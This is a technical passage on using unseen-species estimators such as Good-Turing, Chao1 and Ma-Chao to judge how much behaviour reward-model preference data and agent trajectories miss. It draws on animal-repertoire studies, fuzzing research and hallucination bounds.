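For the 10,000 example responses, the raw-frequency calculation gives (300 + 240 + 210 + 180)/10,000, or 9.3%, at a threshold of five, while Good-Turing gives 10.8%. In general, the raw-frequency figure at threshold $\tau$ equals the Good-Turing figure at $\tau - 1$. The difference is modest at a threshold of five, but at a threshold of one the raw-frequency figure is zero and the Good-Turing figure is 3%. The published figures are reasonable, slightly low measures of thin support, but they contain no information about unseen states.

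The match between the two domains also looks much less impressive after some arithmetic. In the hospital data, 94.9% is 261 of 275 admissions, and the remaining 14 could include at most two diagnosis codes that occurred five or more times. In the sensor data, about 1,588 windows belong to states with no more than four windows each, which requires at least 397 such states. The same recordings cover only 12 activities. If each activity were a state, at most 48 windows could belong to states that small, and the blind-spot mass could not exceed 2.9%. Even with the 78 states of the PAMAP2 data, it could not exceed 20%.

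The sensor data gives a figure of less than 3% or about 95%, depending on the bins. Pal and colleagues used the finest bins only for the comparison with the hospital, and even finer bins would have pushed the figure toward 100%. The sensor and hospital figures match at 95% because of how finely they divided each dataset, so it would be a mistake to expect the same number from preference data.

### Dividing text and agent behavior into types

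Researchers in other fields face the same problem. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, treats the choice of what corresponds to a species as crucial. Zoologists use an ethogram, a catalogue of behaviors, to record what an animal does. In *Investigating Unused Tools for the Animal Behavioral Diversity Toolkit*, Brereton and Fernandez (2022) suggest using Chao1 to estimate how many behaviors an observer has not yet seen, but warn that a detailed ethogram and a vague one give different results for the same animal.

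The simplest option for text is a taxonomy, a list of categories to which a person or a language model assigns each response. Taxonomies are easy to explain and reuse. However, when the list is drawn up in advance, unexpected responses can only go in a category such as "other", which counts as seen after one response. A developer could therefore reach 100% sample coverage without learning anything about unusual behavior.

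Li and colleagues built their categories from records of real people working with coding agents. They had a language model describe the main failure in each of 738 failed sessions, and counted two failures as the same type if one concrete safeguard would detect or prevent both. Grouping the descriptions by similarity gave 538 types, while grouping them with a language model gave 451. Allowing several failures per session raised the number to 1,473.

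Two sensible groupings of the same descriptions sort the 738 failures into 538 types and 451 types. At least 338 types must occur exactly once under the first grouping, and at least 164 under the second. Li and colleagues had 4,961 sessions in total, including the successful ones. If those sessions were a sample from a longer stream, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next session reveals a new type of failure would be at least 6.8% under the first grouping, but could be as low as 3.3% under the second.

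Similarity grouping usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The user then chooses how similar two texts must be to belong together, and this choice can matter a lot. In *CLUE* (2026), all eight major types of event in a dataset remained at a similarity threshold of 0.85, but only five remained at 0.70 and one at 0.55. A preference dataset would allow a similar check. A threshold that merges refusals with harmful answers is too loose, whatever the resulting estimate.

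Changing the method can matter as much as changing the threshold. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) revisits a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters and finds that labels assigned from the text itself give the equivalent of about six equally common metaphors. Embeddings also tend to reflect topic more than quality. A correct proof and a proof with one wrong sign may have nearly identical embeddings, but a judge would score them very differently.

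Some clustering algorithms put isolated points in a "noise" group. *UCS* (2026), which estimates unseen types to choose demonstrations for a prompt, lets users drop that group. Dropping it is risky when estimating what a preference dataset missed, because many of the isolated points are the singletons the estimate depends on.

Another approach is to group responses by meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) treats responses with equivalent meanings as one species, and also considers a graded version based on how likely one response is to imply another. Grouping by meaning works well for short factual answers, but it is harder to tell whether two long pieces of advice mean the same thing.

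The distance-based version of the leave-one-out check needs no sharp boundaries between types. *DRIFT* (2025) instead spreads each response over a region of embedding space and measures how much of the high-reward area a model's responses cover. The chosen distance, or the width of the spread, then determines what counts as one behavior, as the bins did before. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) develops diversity measures that account for the similarity between species, which the usual ecological measures ignore. These measures are useful for describing the responses in a dataset, but they don't estimate what is absent.

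The choice of what counts as one behavior matters even more for agent trajectories. Suppose an agent has 20 kinds of action, such as opening a file or running a test. A short sample will contain all 20, so the missing mass for single actions is zero. There are 8,000 possible sequences of three actions and 3.2 million of five. Complete trajectories rarely repeat, so their missing mass is close to 100%. Neither value helps anyone decide whether to trust a reward model.

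The safeguard rule that Li and colleagues used suggests a better criterion. For a reward model, two responses should count as the same type if labels on one would teach the model to score the other correctly. A developer couldn't test every pair, but could test a proposed grouping by removing all the labels for one type, retraining the reward model, and checking its accuracy on that type. If accuracy hardly changes, the model can score that type using what it learned from the others, and the grouping is finer than it needs to be.

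### A curve instead of a number

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) conclude that whether a collection of prompt instructions looks nearly complete depends on how finely one divides it into types. For each of five benchmarks, they collected 180 short instructions that change a language model's behavior when added to a prompt. They counted two instructions as the same type if they shared a large enough fraction of their combined words. With a threshold of one half, nearly every instruction was its own type and the estimated missing mass stayed near 100%. With a threshold of one quarter, the Chao1 estimate of the total number of types was about 191 for one benchmark and 550 for another.

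Anyone applying these methods to preference data should therefore report the estimate across a range of groupings, from fine to coarse. The Good-Turing estimate is 100% when every response is its own type and zero when all responses are one type. It never rises as types merge, because merging cannot create singletons. No single level of grouping gives the true answer, but if one dataset's estimate is lower than another's at every level, under the same grouping rule, the first dataset is closer to exhausting its source by any of those standards.

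The reward model's accuracy can show how finely to divide behavior into types. Suppose the model agrees with judges on 80% of held-out comparisons. At a coarse setting, 3% of comparisons involve a type absent from the training data, and agreement on those is only 60%. At a finer setting, 28% of comparisons involve an absent type, but agreement on those is 79%, against 80.4% for the rest. The finer distinctions barely affect this model's accuracy, so the 28% figure would greatly exaggerate the problem, while the 3% figure covers comparisons where the model does much worse.

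### Whose behavior the data describes

An estimate from preference data describes the process that produced the data, including how the prompts were chosen. A developer may choose prompts that are difficult, safety-related or easy to judge, and users will send different ones.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much the source of the prompts can matter. They had a new model write the next reply in past conversations and used the replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Predicted and actual rates differed by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They predicted rates of known misbehavior, not the share of behavior left unseen, but old prompts could distort estimates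 of that share too.

The estimate also depends on which policy writes the responses. Spangher and colleagues estimated 337 types of instruction for one benchmark when a small model proposed them, and 1,061 when a frontier model did. Chao1 can't correct for this difference because it estimates how many types remain unseen from the source that was sampled, not how many a different policy would produce.

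Developers then filter the data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, selects comparisons by how difficult they are for a model. Filtering out strange or badly written responses removes singletons and lowers the Good-Turing estimate, while filtering out near-duplicates makes common types rare in the sample and raises it. If someone kept just one response of each type in the 10,000-response example, all 900 remaining responses would be singletons, and the estimate of the policy's missing mass would rise from about 3% to 100%. It is safer to run the estimator on the policy's unfiltered responses.

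Weights can correct for some mismatches between the tasks tested and the tasks users send. If a tester draws tasks with probability $Q(x)$ but users will send them with probability $P(x)$, the tester can count each new failure $P(x)/Q(x)$ times. Li and colleagues tried this by sampling short coding sessions twice as often as long ones. A new failure in a long session then counted about 1.5 times, and one in a short session 0.75 times. With this sampling, they had to test roughly 100 to 200 more sessions, on average, to reach the same level of assurance.

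The correction requires the tester to know the ratio, and the ratio must have an upper limit. These conditions are realistic for someone who controls which tasks go into a test, but much less so for preference data collected from an old policy. If the old policy never produces a certain type of response, reweighting the data can't make up for its absence.

### Counting unseen behavior directly

A sample from the target policy makes most of this unnecessary. Suppose a company has the 10,000 labeled responses and draws 1,000 new ones from the policy it plans to release, using prompts like those it expects from users. It finds that 120 of the new responses belong to no type in the dataset, so the unseen share is about 12%. Each response is an independent trial with the same chance of being unseen, so the count is binomial and the 95% interval is about 10% to 14%.

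The new figure is consistent with the Good-Turing estimate of 3% because that estimate was for the old policy on the old prompts, while the new one is for the behavior the company cares about. The new figure is also more precise than the Good-Turing guarantee, which had a margin of 5.1 percentage points even with 10,000 responses. The company doesn't need judges for the new responses, because it only has to identify their types. It could use the same method to count responses whose type has fewer than five labels.

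The interval's reliability depends on how responses are grouped and sampled. The company should fix its grouping rule before looking at the new responses, and the rule must be able to return "no match" instead of forcing every response into the nearest existing type. Treating 20 replies to one user as 20 independent observations makes the interval too optimistic, and so does checking the count every day and stopping on a good day. Li and colleagues designed their method for repeated checking, and it gives an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure that stays valid however often the tester looks.

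A company can take such a sample before release by having any checkpoint of a policy in training answer realistic prompts, such as the replayed conversations that Williams and colleagues used. Each new checkpoint needs its own sample. The prompts can also be unrepresentative, as Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the model, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A deployment sample also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that.

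Even without a sample from the target policy, Good-Turing can help a company decide whether to keep collecting from the same source.

It is also useful once the company has labeled the new responses. Suppose 70 of the 120 unseen responses are the only ones of their type among the 1,000. When each new response is compared with the old dataset and the rest of the new sample, only those 70 have no match, so the estimated unseen share after labeling all 1,000 is 70/1,000, or 7%. The direct count of 12% can't provide this figure because it measures what was missing before the new labels. Predicting how many new types the next batch would reveal, or how many types remain unseen in total, also requires the species estimators.

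Neither method can rule out very rare behavior with a small sample. If none of the 1,000 new responses is of an unseen type, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the unseen share is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million responses, none of an unseen type.

### The missing test on preference data

No published study appears to have run an unseen-species estimator on a preference dataset and checked the result against a reward model's failures. The case for using these estimators on such data therefore rests on mathematics and results from other kinds of data.

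The closest work on preference data uses a different measure, connectivity, which is how well the comparisons determine reward differences on a target dataset. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, tested them all on one target dataset, and found that connectivity helped explain which models were more accurate. This shows that researchers can compute a coverage measure on real preference data and compare it with accuracy. But connectivity depends on how comparisons link responses, which a count of singletons does not measure. *UCS* uses demonstrations, Li and colleagues use failures of coding agents, and neither tests a reward model.

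The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could group the responses in a public preference dataset into types at several levels of detail, use the Good-Turing estimator to estimate the missing mass at each level, and train a reward model on the data. Judges would then compare new responses, some from the policy that produced the dataset and some from a newer one. For the first policy, the researcher could check the Good-Turing estimate against the actual share of new responses that belong to unseen types. For both policies, she could compare the reward model's accuracy on types with no, few and many examples in the dataset, holding the difficulty of the comparisons constant. If accuracy were the same for all three groups at every level of detail, counting unseen types would be of little use for predicting where a reward model fails.

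## How the estimators perform where the answer is known

Biologists and software testers have applied species statistics to behavior for decades, and in some of their studies they know the right answer. A biologist can simulate a bird with a chosen repertoire, or record a real one for so many years that she has probably missed few of its songs. These tests give a rough idea of how large the errors are. They also show that accuracy depends heavily on how each observation relates to the one before it, which matters here because agents and preference datasets rarely supply independent draws.

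### Catalogues of animal behavior

In the early 1970s, a biologist making an ethogram might watch a single bird species for hundreds of hours, or a primate for more than a thousand, and decide by intuition when the catalogue was complete enough. In 1977, Robert Fagen and R. N. Goldman published a more systematic method. They treated each kind of act as a species, fitted a standard curve to the number of times each kind was observed, and used the curve to estimate how many kinds the observer had not seen.

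*On the Estimation of Total Behavioral Repertories in Ants* (Wilson and Fagen, 1974) applied an early version of these estimators to the workers of a small North American ant. In 51 hours, Wilson and Fagen recorded 1,962 acts of 27 kinds, such as carrying eggs and grooming the queen. The fitted curve gave a total of 29 kinds, with a 95% interval of 27 to 35, and a sample coverage of 99.95%, which means the unseen kinds together made up an estimated one act in 2,000.

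The estimators from the previous sections give a slightly different answer for the same ants. The rarest behavior, carrying a live nestmate, made up 0.15% of the acts, or about three acts. There were no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero and Chao1 adds nothing to the 27. The two extra behaviors come entirely from the tail of the fitted curve, so they are only as believable as the assumption that the curve has the right shape.

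The interval became very wide with less data. Wilson and Fagen had only 45 acts, of four kinds, from a rare ant that was part worker and part male and died eleven days after its discovery. They estimated a repertoire of seven kinds of act, with an interval of 4 to 27.

High coverage can still leave obvious gaps. In *Social Organization in Leptothorax Ants*, Herbers watched three colonies of a related species for 60 hours and recorded 46 kinds of worker behavior. The sample coverage was 99.4%, 99.7% and 99.8%, yet some behaviors appeared in only one or two of the colonies. The colony with the highest coverage had no queen, so its workers could not perform queen-directed behaviors. Its 99.8% coverage applied only to behavior in a queenless nest, and could not be used to predict what the same workers would do if a queen were present.

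Wilson and Fagen advised biologists to repeat the analysis in each context, and listed floods, invasions by other ants and moves to a new nest as contexts they had not observed. Likewise, a developer can't infer from 99.8% coverage of answers to single questions how the policy behaves when it has tools.

### Simulated birds with known repertoires

Nobody could check the estimates in these ant studies, because the true number of behaviors was unknown. Botero, Mudge and colleagues (2008), in *How Reliable are the Methods for Estimating Repertoire Size?*, avoided this problem by simulating birds with known repertoire sizes. They gave five simulated birds repertoires of 160, 170, 180, 190 and 200 song elements, and had each bird sing 2,000 elements in each of six styles. They then estimated each repertoire size from the first 250 elements, the first 500, and so on up to 2,000.

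Botero and colleagues compared simple counting with two other methods. Curve fitting plots the number of different elements against the length of the recording and extends the curve to the level where it flattens out. Capture-recapture divides the recording into blocks and estimates the total from how often elements recur in different blocks. They did not test Good-Turing or Chao1, but capture-recapture uses the same evidence, the pattern of repeat sightings.

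The table shows the capture-recapture estimates for the bird with 200 elements, using its first 250 elements in blocks of five.

| How the bird orders its song | Estimated repertoire (true value 200) |
|---|---|
| At random, all elements equally common | 214 |
| At random, half the elements five times as common as the rest | 177 |
| Fixed strings of five elements, in random order | 218 |
| Fixed strings, each sung five times in a row | 41 |
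| Random strings, each sung five times in a row | 60 |
| The whole repertoire in order, then again from the start | 490 |

The repertoire and the length of the recording are the same in every row, but the highest estimate is twelve times the lowest.

The bird that sings each fixed string of five elements five times in a row uses 25 places per string, so the recording has room for only ten strings and at most 50 different elements. Good-Turing and Chao1 assume independent draws. Because every element in the recording occurs at least five times, Good-Turing would give a missing mass of zero and Chao1 would add nothing to the count, even though at least three quarters of the repertoire is missing. Good-Turing failed in the same way on the sticky Markov chain, which stayed in each state for about 100 steps.

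The bird that cycles through its repertoire produces the opposite error. Its first 250 elements are all 200, followed by the first 50 again, which makes 150 singletons and 50 doubletons. Good-Turing would put the missing mass at 150/250, or 60%, when nothing is missing. Chao1 would estimate a total of about 424. The bird avoids repeating itself, so elements that would normally have recurred by chance look rare. Something similar could happen when a developer asks a model for several answers, each different from the last.

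Botero and colleagues concluded that for five of the six styles, neither estimation method beat simple counting. The choice of sample sizes helps to explain this result. A random sample of 1,000 draws from 200 equally common elements misses only one or two of them, and five of the eight sample sizes were at least that large, which left little to estimate. At 250 draws, a count would find about 143 of the 200 elements, while capture-recapture gave an estimate of 214. A preference dataset is probably more like the 250-draw sample, with many types still to find, so the conclusion about counting may not apply to it.

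The errors from curve fitting are harder to excuse. In 78 of the 240 samples, the fitted curve flattened out below the number of elements the bird had already sung. For one bird and style, curve fitting gave estimates above 10,000 at seven of the eight sample sizes. The average correlation between the curves and the data was still 0.991, so a curve can fit the observations closely and be useless for predicting how many types remain.

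The methods also often put the birds in the wrong order, which matters to anyone hoping to rank preference datasets by coverage. Botero and colleagues suggest ranking two birds only when their confidence intervals don't overlap. For birds that sang fixed strings five times over, that rule would have prevented any ranking, even after 2,000 elements.

### Wrens recorded for twelve years

Some real birds also repeat themselves. The rufous-and-white wren of Costa Rica sings one song about eleven times on average before switching, and sometimes more than a hundred times. Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2016) used twelve years of recordings of these wrens in *Estimating repertoire size in a songbird*. They picked 40 males with an average of 3,619 recorded songs each, and counted between 8 and 15 song types per bird.

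The researchers then applied three methods to much less data, using only the first 25 to 150 switches from one song type to another. The full set of 3,619 songs contained 447 switches. Counting switches treats a hundred repetitions of one song in a row as a single observation, which removes most of the dependence that ruined the estimates for the simulated birds.

| Method | Average error, in song types | Average size of the error, ignoring its sign |
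|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Coupon collector | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Curve fitting | −1.0 | 1.2 |

The coupon-collector method calculates how quickly new song types should appear for each possible repertoire size, allowing some songs to be rarer than others, and picks the size that best matches the recording. Capture-recapture was typically off by about 8% when the average repertoire was 11.4 song types, which is good enough for most purposes. It did much worse on a simulated bird with 200 elements, for which it gave 41.

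The correction for repetition could explain much of that improvement. If we treat each block of 25 elements from that simulated bird as one observation of a string, its recording becomes ten random draws from 40 strings. A typical sample has eight strings that occur once and one that occurs twice, which gives a Chao1 estimate of about 38 strings, or 190 elements. Counting strings instead of elements removes the bias, but it leaves only ten independent observations, so the estimate can change a lot by chance. If two strings happened to occur twice and six once, the estimate would drop to 80 elements.

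The wren results also have a weakness, because the "true" repertoire is itself a count, and a song absent from all twelve years would not show up as an error. Harris and colleagues did find a few songs only after thousands of others, including some that made up less than 0.1% of a bird's output. They suggest that songs this rare may hardly affect a bird's life, since a female choosing a mate would probably never hear them. Rare behaviors matter more to a developer, because training can make them common.

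### Repertoires with many rare types

A repertoire of eleven song types is easier to estimate than one with a long tail of rare types. In *Estimating vocal repertoire size is like collecting coupons*, Kershenbaum, Freeberg and Gammon fitted curves to the signal frequencies of mockingbirds, chickadees and rock hyraxes, which used a few signals often and many rarely. The researchers then simulated repertoires of 200, 736 and 1,944 signals with frequencies that followed those curves, and took samples of up to twice the size of the repertoire.

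Counting and curve fitting both greatly underestimated the repertoire size. In the simulations based on mockingbirds and chickadees, the final count was many times lower than the true repertoire, even though the discovery curve had apparently leveled off. Capture-recapture did no better. A flat discovery curve shows that further observations rarely reveal new types, which can happen even when a great many rare types remain unseen.

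Only the coupon-collector method came close to the true totals, but it had an advantage. It estimates the probabilities of unseen signals by choosing between two families of curve, and the researchers had generated the simulated signals from those same two families. The test therefore shows that the method works when its assumption about rare signals is true. With the wrens, where nobody could guarantee that assumption, it had the largest typical error of the three methods.

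Estimating the total number of behavior types a policy has requires a similar assumption, and the estimate depends on it as heavily as it did in the power-law example.

### Estimates that nobody can check

Most field studies have no true answer to compare an estimate with. Osiejuk and Kubacka (2023), in *Male song of the Aquatic Warbler, a promiscuous bird without paternal care*, applied Chao1 to the songs of 40 males. For the 23 males with long enough recordings, the first 200 phrases contained about 83 types on average. Chao1 estimated an average repertoire of about 150 types across all 40 males, while the researchers had counted an average of 88 in their full recordings.

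The counts were very likely too low. Among the 23 males, the first 100 phrases contained about 47 types, and the next 100 added another 35. It is much less clear whether 150 is right, and Osiejuk and Kubacka write that they "cannot be completely certain how well the estimators worked". Chao1 gives a lower bound. The recordings ranged from 25 to 648 phrases, so some of the apparent differences between males could reflect recording length. Each male's recording also came from a single bout of singing.

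The recordings would allow the more modest check that Eriksson suggests, in this case using a male's first 100 phrases to predict how many new types appear in the next 100.

In *Using a behaviour discovery curve to predict optimal observation time*, Jule, Lea and Leaver (2009) watched 31 captive red pandas for 30 hours each and fitted a logarithmic curve to the discovery of new behaviors. The curve predicts how many more behaviors a longer study would find, which helps a researcher decide whether another week of watching is worthwhile. They state that it doesn't estimate the total repertoire. It couldn't, because a logarithmic curve rises without limit, adding the same number of new behaviors each time the observation time doubles. A company deciding whether to buy more labels may only need to predict how many new behaviors those labels would reveal.

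A close match between an estimate and a count can also be meaningless. Peshek and Blumstein (2011), in *Can rarefaction be used to estimate song repertoire size in birds?*, recommended a method called rarefaction because its results resembled their counts of the syllables that American robins sang. In three datasets they counted 166, 180 and 78 syllables across the population, and rarefaction gave the same numbers. But rarefaction calculates how many types a *smaller* sample would have contained. Applied to the whole sample, it returns the count, so the agreement was guaranteed. Rarefaction is useful for comparing samples of different sizes, but it can't estimate how many types a sample missed.

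### When one run contains thousands of types

Software testing provides much more data. In Böhme's 2018 framework, a species can be any program element that a test input exercises, such as a branch, which is one of the paths a program can take at a decision.

A beetle belongs to one species, but a single run of a program can exercise thousands of branches. This changes the meaning of $f_1/n$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a run exercises element $i$. The expected number of new elements in the next run is then

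$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n,$$

which is the familiar formula for the missing mass. With beetles, the probabilities add up to one, so the sum is itself a probability. With program elements they can add up to thousands, and the sum can be greater than one.

In an example from a 2026 paper by Seongmin Lee and Böhme, 1,021 elements have each occurred in exactly one of 100 runs of a program. The usual formula gives 1,021/100, or 10.21. This is a reasonable estimate of the average number of new elements per run, but it cannot be a probability.

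To estimate the *probability* that the next run exercises anything new, we can go back to the leave-one-out check and set aside a whole run at a time. A run contains something new, compared with the other 99, only if it contains at least one singleton. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat M_{\text{run}} = \frac{\text{number of runs containing at least one singleton}}{n}.$$

This is the Ma-Chao estimator, which M. C. Ma and Anne Chao published in 1993. Their example was Chinese poems, each of which contains many characters, and the question was whether the next poem would contain an unfamiliar one. In Lee and Böhme's example, all 1,021 singletons came from just three runs, and the estimate is 0.03.

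Together, the two figures describe the program well. About 3% of runs reach something new, and those runs reach an average of 340 new elements. This could happen if most inputs fail an early format check, while the few that pass reach a large part of the program that the others don't. The 3% is rough because it is based on three such runs, and another hundred runs could easily have included one or six.

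The Ma-Chao estimator is the same as Good-Turing when each run contains exactly one element. It makes no assumption about how elements occur together within a run, but it requires the runs to be independent.

### When the tester steers toward novelty

Many fuzzers deliberately break that requirement. A greybox fuzzer monitors which code each input reaches, saves the inputs that reach new code, and modifies them to create later inputs. This is much more efficient than producing inputs at random, because an input that gets past one obstacle is a good starting point for getting past the next.

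Reusing inputs that found new branches also makes a fuzzer's past runs a poor guide to its future ones. Suppose a fuzzer has run 100,000 inputs, and the last one was the first to reach the program's image-decoding code, where it reached one new branch. Every other known branch has been reached many times. Only one branch has been reached exactly once, so Good-Turing puts the chance that the next run reaches a new branch at 1/100,000, or 0.001%. But a fifth of the fuzzer's runs now use variants of that last input, and one variant in ten reaches another new branch. The true chance is therefore 2%, which is 2,000 times the estimate.

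More data corrects the estimate only slowly. If the discovery rate stays at 2%, another 1,000 runs will find about 20 more branches. Even if all of them remain singletons, the estimate rises to 21/101,000, or about 0.02%, because it still averages over the 100,000 earlier runs. The fuzzer will probably also revisit the new branches, which would then no longer be singletons, lowering the estimate again.

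This error is called adaptive bias. Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators systematically and substantially understate the chance of further discoveries in greybox fuzzing. A tester who stops when the estimate falls below an acceptable level might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the true chance is that low. The researchers also developed new estimators that account for the fuzzer's steering.

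The tester wants to know the chance that the next input exposes a bug when none has so far. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz use the chance of reaching new code as an upper limit, reasoning that an input that exposes a new bug will usually reach new code as well. This reasoning doesn't apply to reward models, because a reward model can give a bad score to a type of response that occurs thousands of times in its training data. The chance of a new type is therefore not an upper limit on the chance of a bad score.

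### How much code can a fuzzer reach?

Testers also want to know the maximum number of elements a fuzzer could reach, which corresponds to richness. A fuzzer that has covered 6,000 branches is nearly finished if the maximum is 6,100, but has covered less than a third if it is 20,000. The total number of branches in the program may exceed this maximum because some code may be impossible to reach, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a given piece of code is reachable. In *Reachable Coverage* (2023), Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues proposed estimating the maximum with species-richness estimators.

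It is hard to tell how well such an estimate works without a known maximum. A fuzzer that finds no new code for a week may have reached everything, or it may be stuck. Running it longer gives a better lower bound, but as with the twelve years of wren recordings, any elements it still hasn't found are missing from both the estimate and the benchmark.

In 2025 Liyanage and colleagues proposed two ways to test these estimators. The first is to generate large artificial programs whose reachable parts are known. The second is to take real programs, where the amount of reachable code is unknown, group the test inputs into larger or smaller sampling units, and check whether the estimate changes. Unit size doesn't affect how much code is reachable, so a reliable estimator should give roughly the same answer each time.

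The simulated bird that repeated its strings would fail this second check badly. Chao1 adds nothing to the 50 or fewer elements in the recording when the units are single elements, but gives about 190 when the units are whole strings. A disagreement that large suggests that the observations are not independent, and detecting it doesn't require knowing the true total. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because every grouping could miss the same unreachable or very rare behavior.

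### Why the errors run in opposite directions

All these estimators measure how surprising each past observation was compared with the rest, and assume that the next observation has the same chance of being a surprise. Their errors depend on how that assumption fails.

The estimate is too low for a singer that repeats itself, because each element comes with several copies and few are singletons. A singer that avoids repetition produces too many singletons, which makes the estimate too high. Dividing all of a program's singletons by the number of runs gives a high figure because one surprising run can add hundreds of singletons. Steering toward novelty lowers the estimate relative to the truth, since the next input is more likely to find something new than most earlier inputs were.

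Several of these errors can occur in one dataset, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Lee and Böhme's formula gave 10.21 instead of 0.03, too high by a factor of 340, while the imaginary image decoder made the estimate too low by a factor of 2,000. Someone who knows only that the data are "not independent" can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Agent trajectories combine repetition with bundling. Suppose a developer records 200 trajectories of 50 actions each and sorts the 10,000 actions into types. She finds 500 singletons, all of them in 30 of the trajectories. The same data then give three different figures:

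- The next action has a 5% chance of being new, if it comes from a random point in a new trajectory like these (500/10,000).
- The next trajectory will contain an average of 2.5 new types of action (500/200).
- The next trajectory has a 15% chance of containing anything new (30/200).

The first figure can be too low because when the leave-one-out check sets aside a single action, other actions from the same trajectory can still match it. If another 300 actions have matches only within their own trajectory, setting aside whole trajectories raises the estimate from 5% to 8%. Those 300 actions could also raise the number of trajectories that contain something new above 30. The Ma-Chao estimator handles this correctly as long as "singleton" means a type that occurs in only one *trajectory*, however many times it occurs there.

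New actions cluster together, so the share of trajectories that contain something new (15%) can't be calculated from the chance that a single action is new (5%). If actions were independent, 92% of 50-action trajectories would contain something new ($1-0.95^{50}$). The 15% is the useful figure for a company deciding how many trajectories a person should review.

### Preference data that someone chose

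Developers often select which responses to send to judges. They might pick the comparisons that the reward model is least sure about, or the responses least like those already labeled. This active selection can push a Good-Turing estimate up or down.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 randomly chosen responses, of which 100 are singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 1%. The developer finds the singletons interesting and collects five variants of each, which is a sensible way to teach the reward model about them. The dataset now has 10,500 responses and no singletons, so the estimate falls to zero. But the policy hasn't changed, and it is still about as likely as before to produce a type that the dataset lacks. The new variants improve the labels for 100 known types, but they also remove the singletons that the estimate depends on.

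Discarding common responses has the opposite effect, as it did when developers filtered out near-duplicates. If she instead drops 9,000 common responses because the reward model already scores them well, the same 100 singletons give an estimate of 10%.

The remedy, as with filtering, is to run the estimator on a random sample that the developer sets aside before selecting anything. It can then spend its labeling budget on whichever comparisons it finds most useful without damaging its estimate of what is missing.

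Repeated rounds of collection cause adaptive bias even when the developer samples at random within each round. Labels from one round change the reward model, which changes the policy that generates the next round's responses. Suppose there are three rounds of 10,000 responses, and the combined data has 50 singletons from the first two rounds and 400 from the third. Pooling everything gives 450/30,000, or 1.5%. But only the third round's policy is still in use, and 400 of its 10,000 responses have no match anywhere else in the data, which gives 4%. The pooled estimate is lower because the older observations dilute the newer ones, as in the fuzzing example.

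The 4% is a fair estimate for the third policy, provided its responses are independent and the policy doesn't change. After another round of training, the fourth policy may produce different types of responses. To see how much that matters, the developer can record her estimate before each new round, then measure the share of new responses that are of unseen types. If the estimate was 4% and the share is 12%, the difference includes both the estimator's error and the change in the policy. To separate them, she can draw another random sample from the old policy and measure the share of unseen types there.

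## Unseen-species estimates applied to language models

Researchers have counted species in language models' training data and answers, and in the prompts people write for them. A species can be a fact about a person, a word that follows two others, or the name of a theorem. Some tested their estimates on held-out data, while others extrapolated far beyond anything they had checked.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

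Suppose a training corpus contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a language model fitted to that corpus should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Here the people are the species and the corpus is the sample. The Good-Turing estimate implies that about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gave. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer the missing ones from the others, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model could avoid mistakes by answering "I don't know", but pretraining makes it imitate its corpus, so it states a date about as often as the corpus does, and nearly every date it gives for these people is wrong.

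Let $\text{sr}$ be the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples $N$. Let $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

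The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, it is the difference between their total probability under the model and under the training distribution. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model's $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can make $\delta$ larger. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, and models trained further can have lower error rates.

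With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the bound is 18.0%. With a million examples it is 7.7%, and with 100,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative. The singleton rate can still be a good estimate of the error at that size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training data contains no errors. Allowing several wordings or some false statements would probably raise the error rate. The assumption of random answers matters much more, because without it a model could infer facts missing from its training data.

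Kalai and colleagues use the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK as an example of a question with a pattern. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got 1. V3's mistake came from a poor model rather than a missing fact, and a singleton count could not have predicted it.

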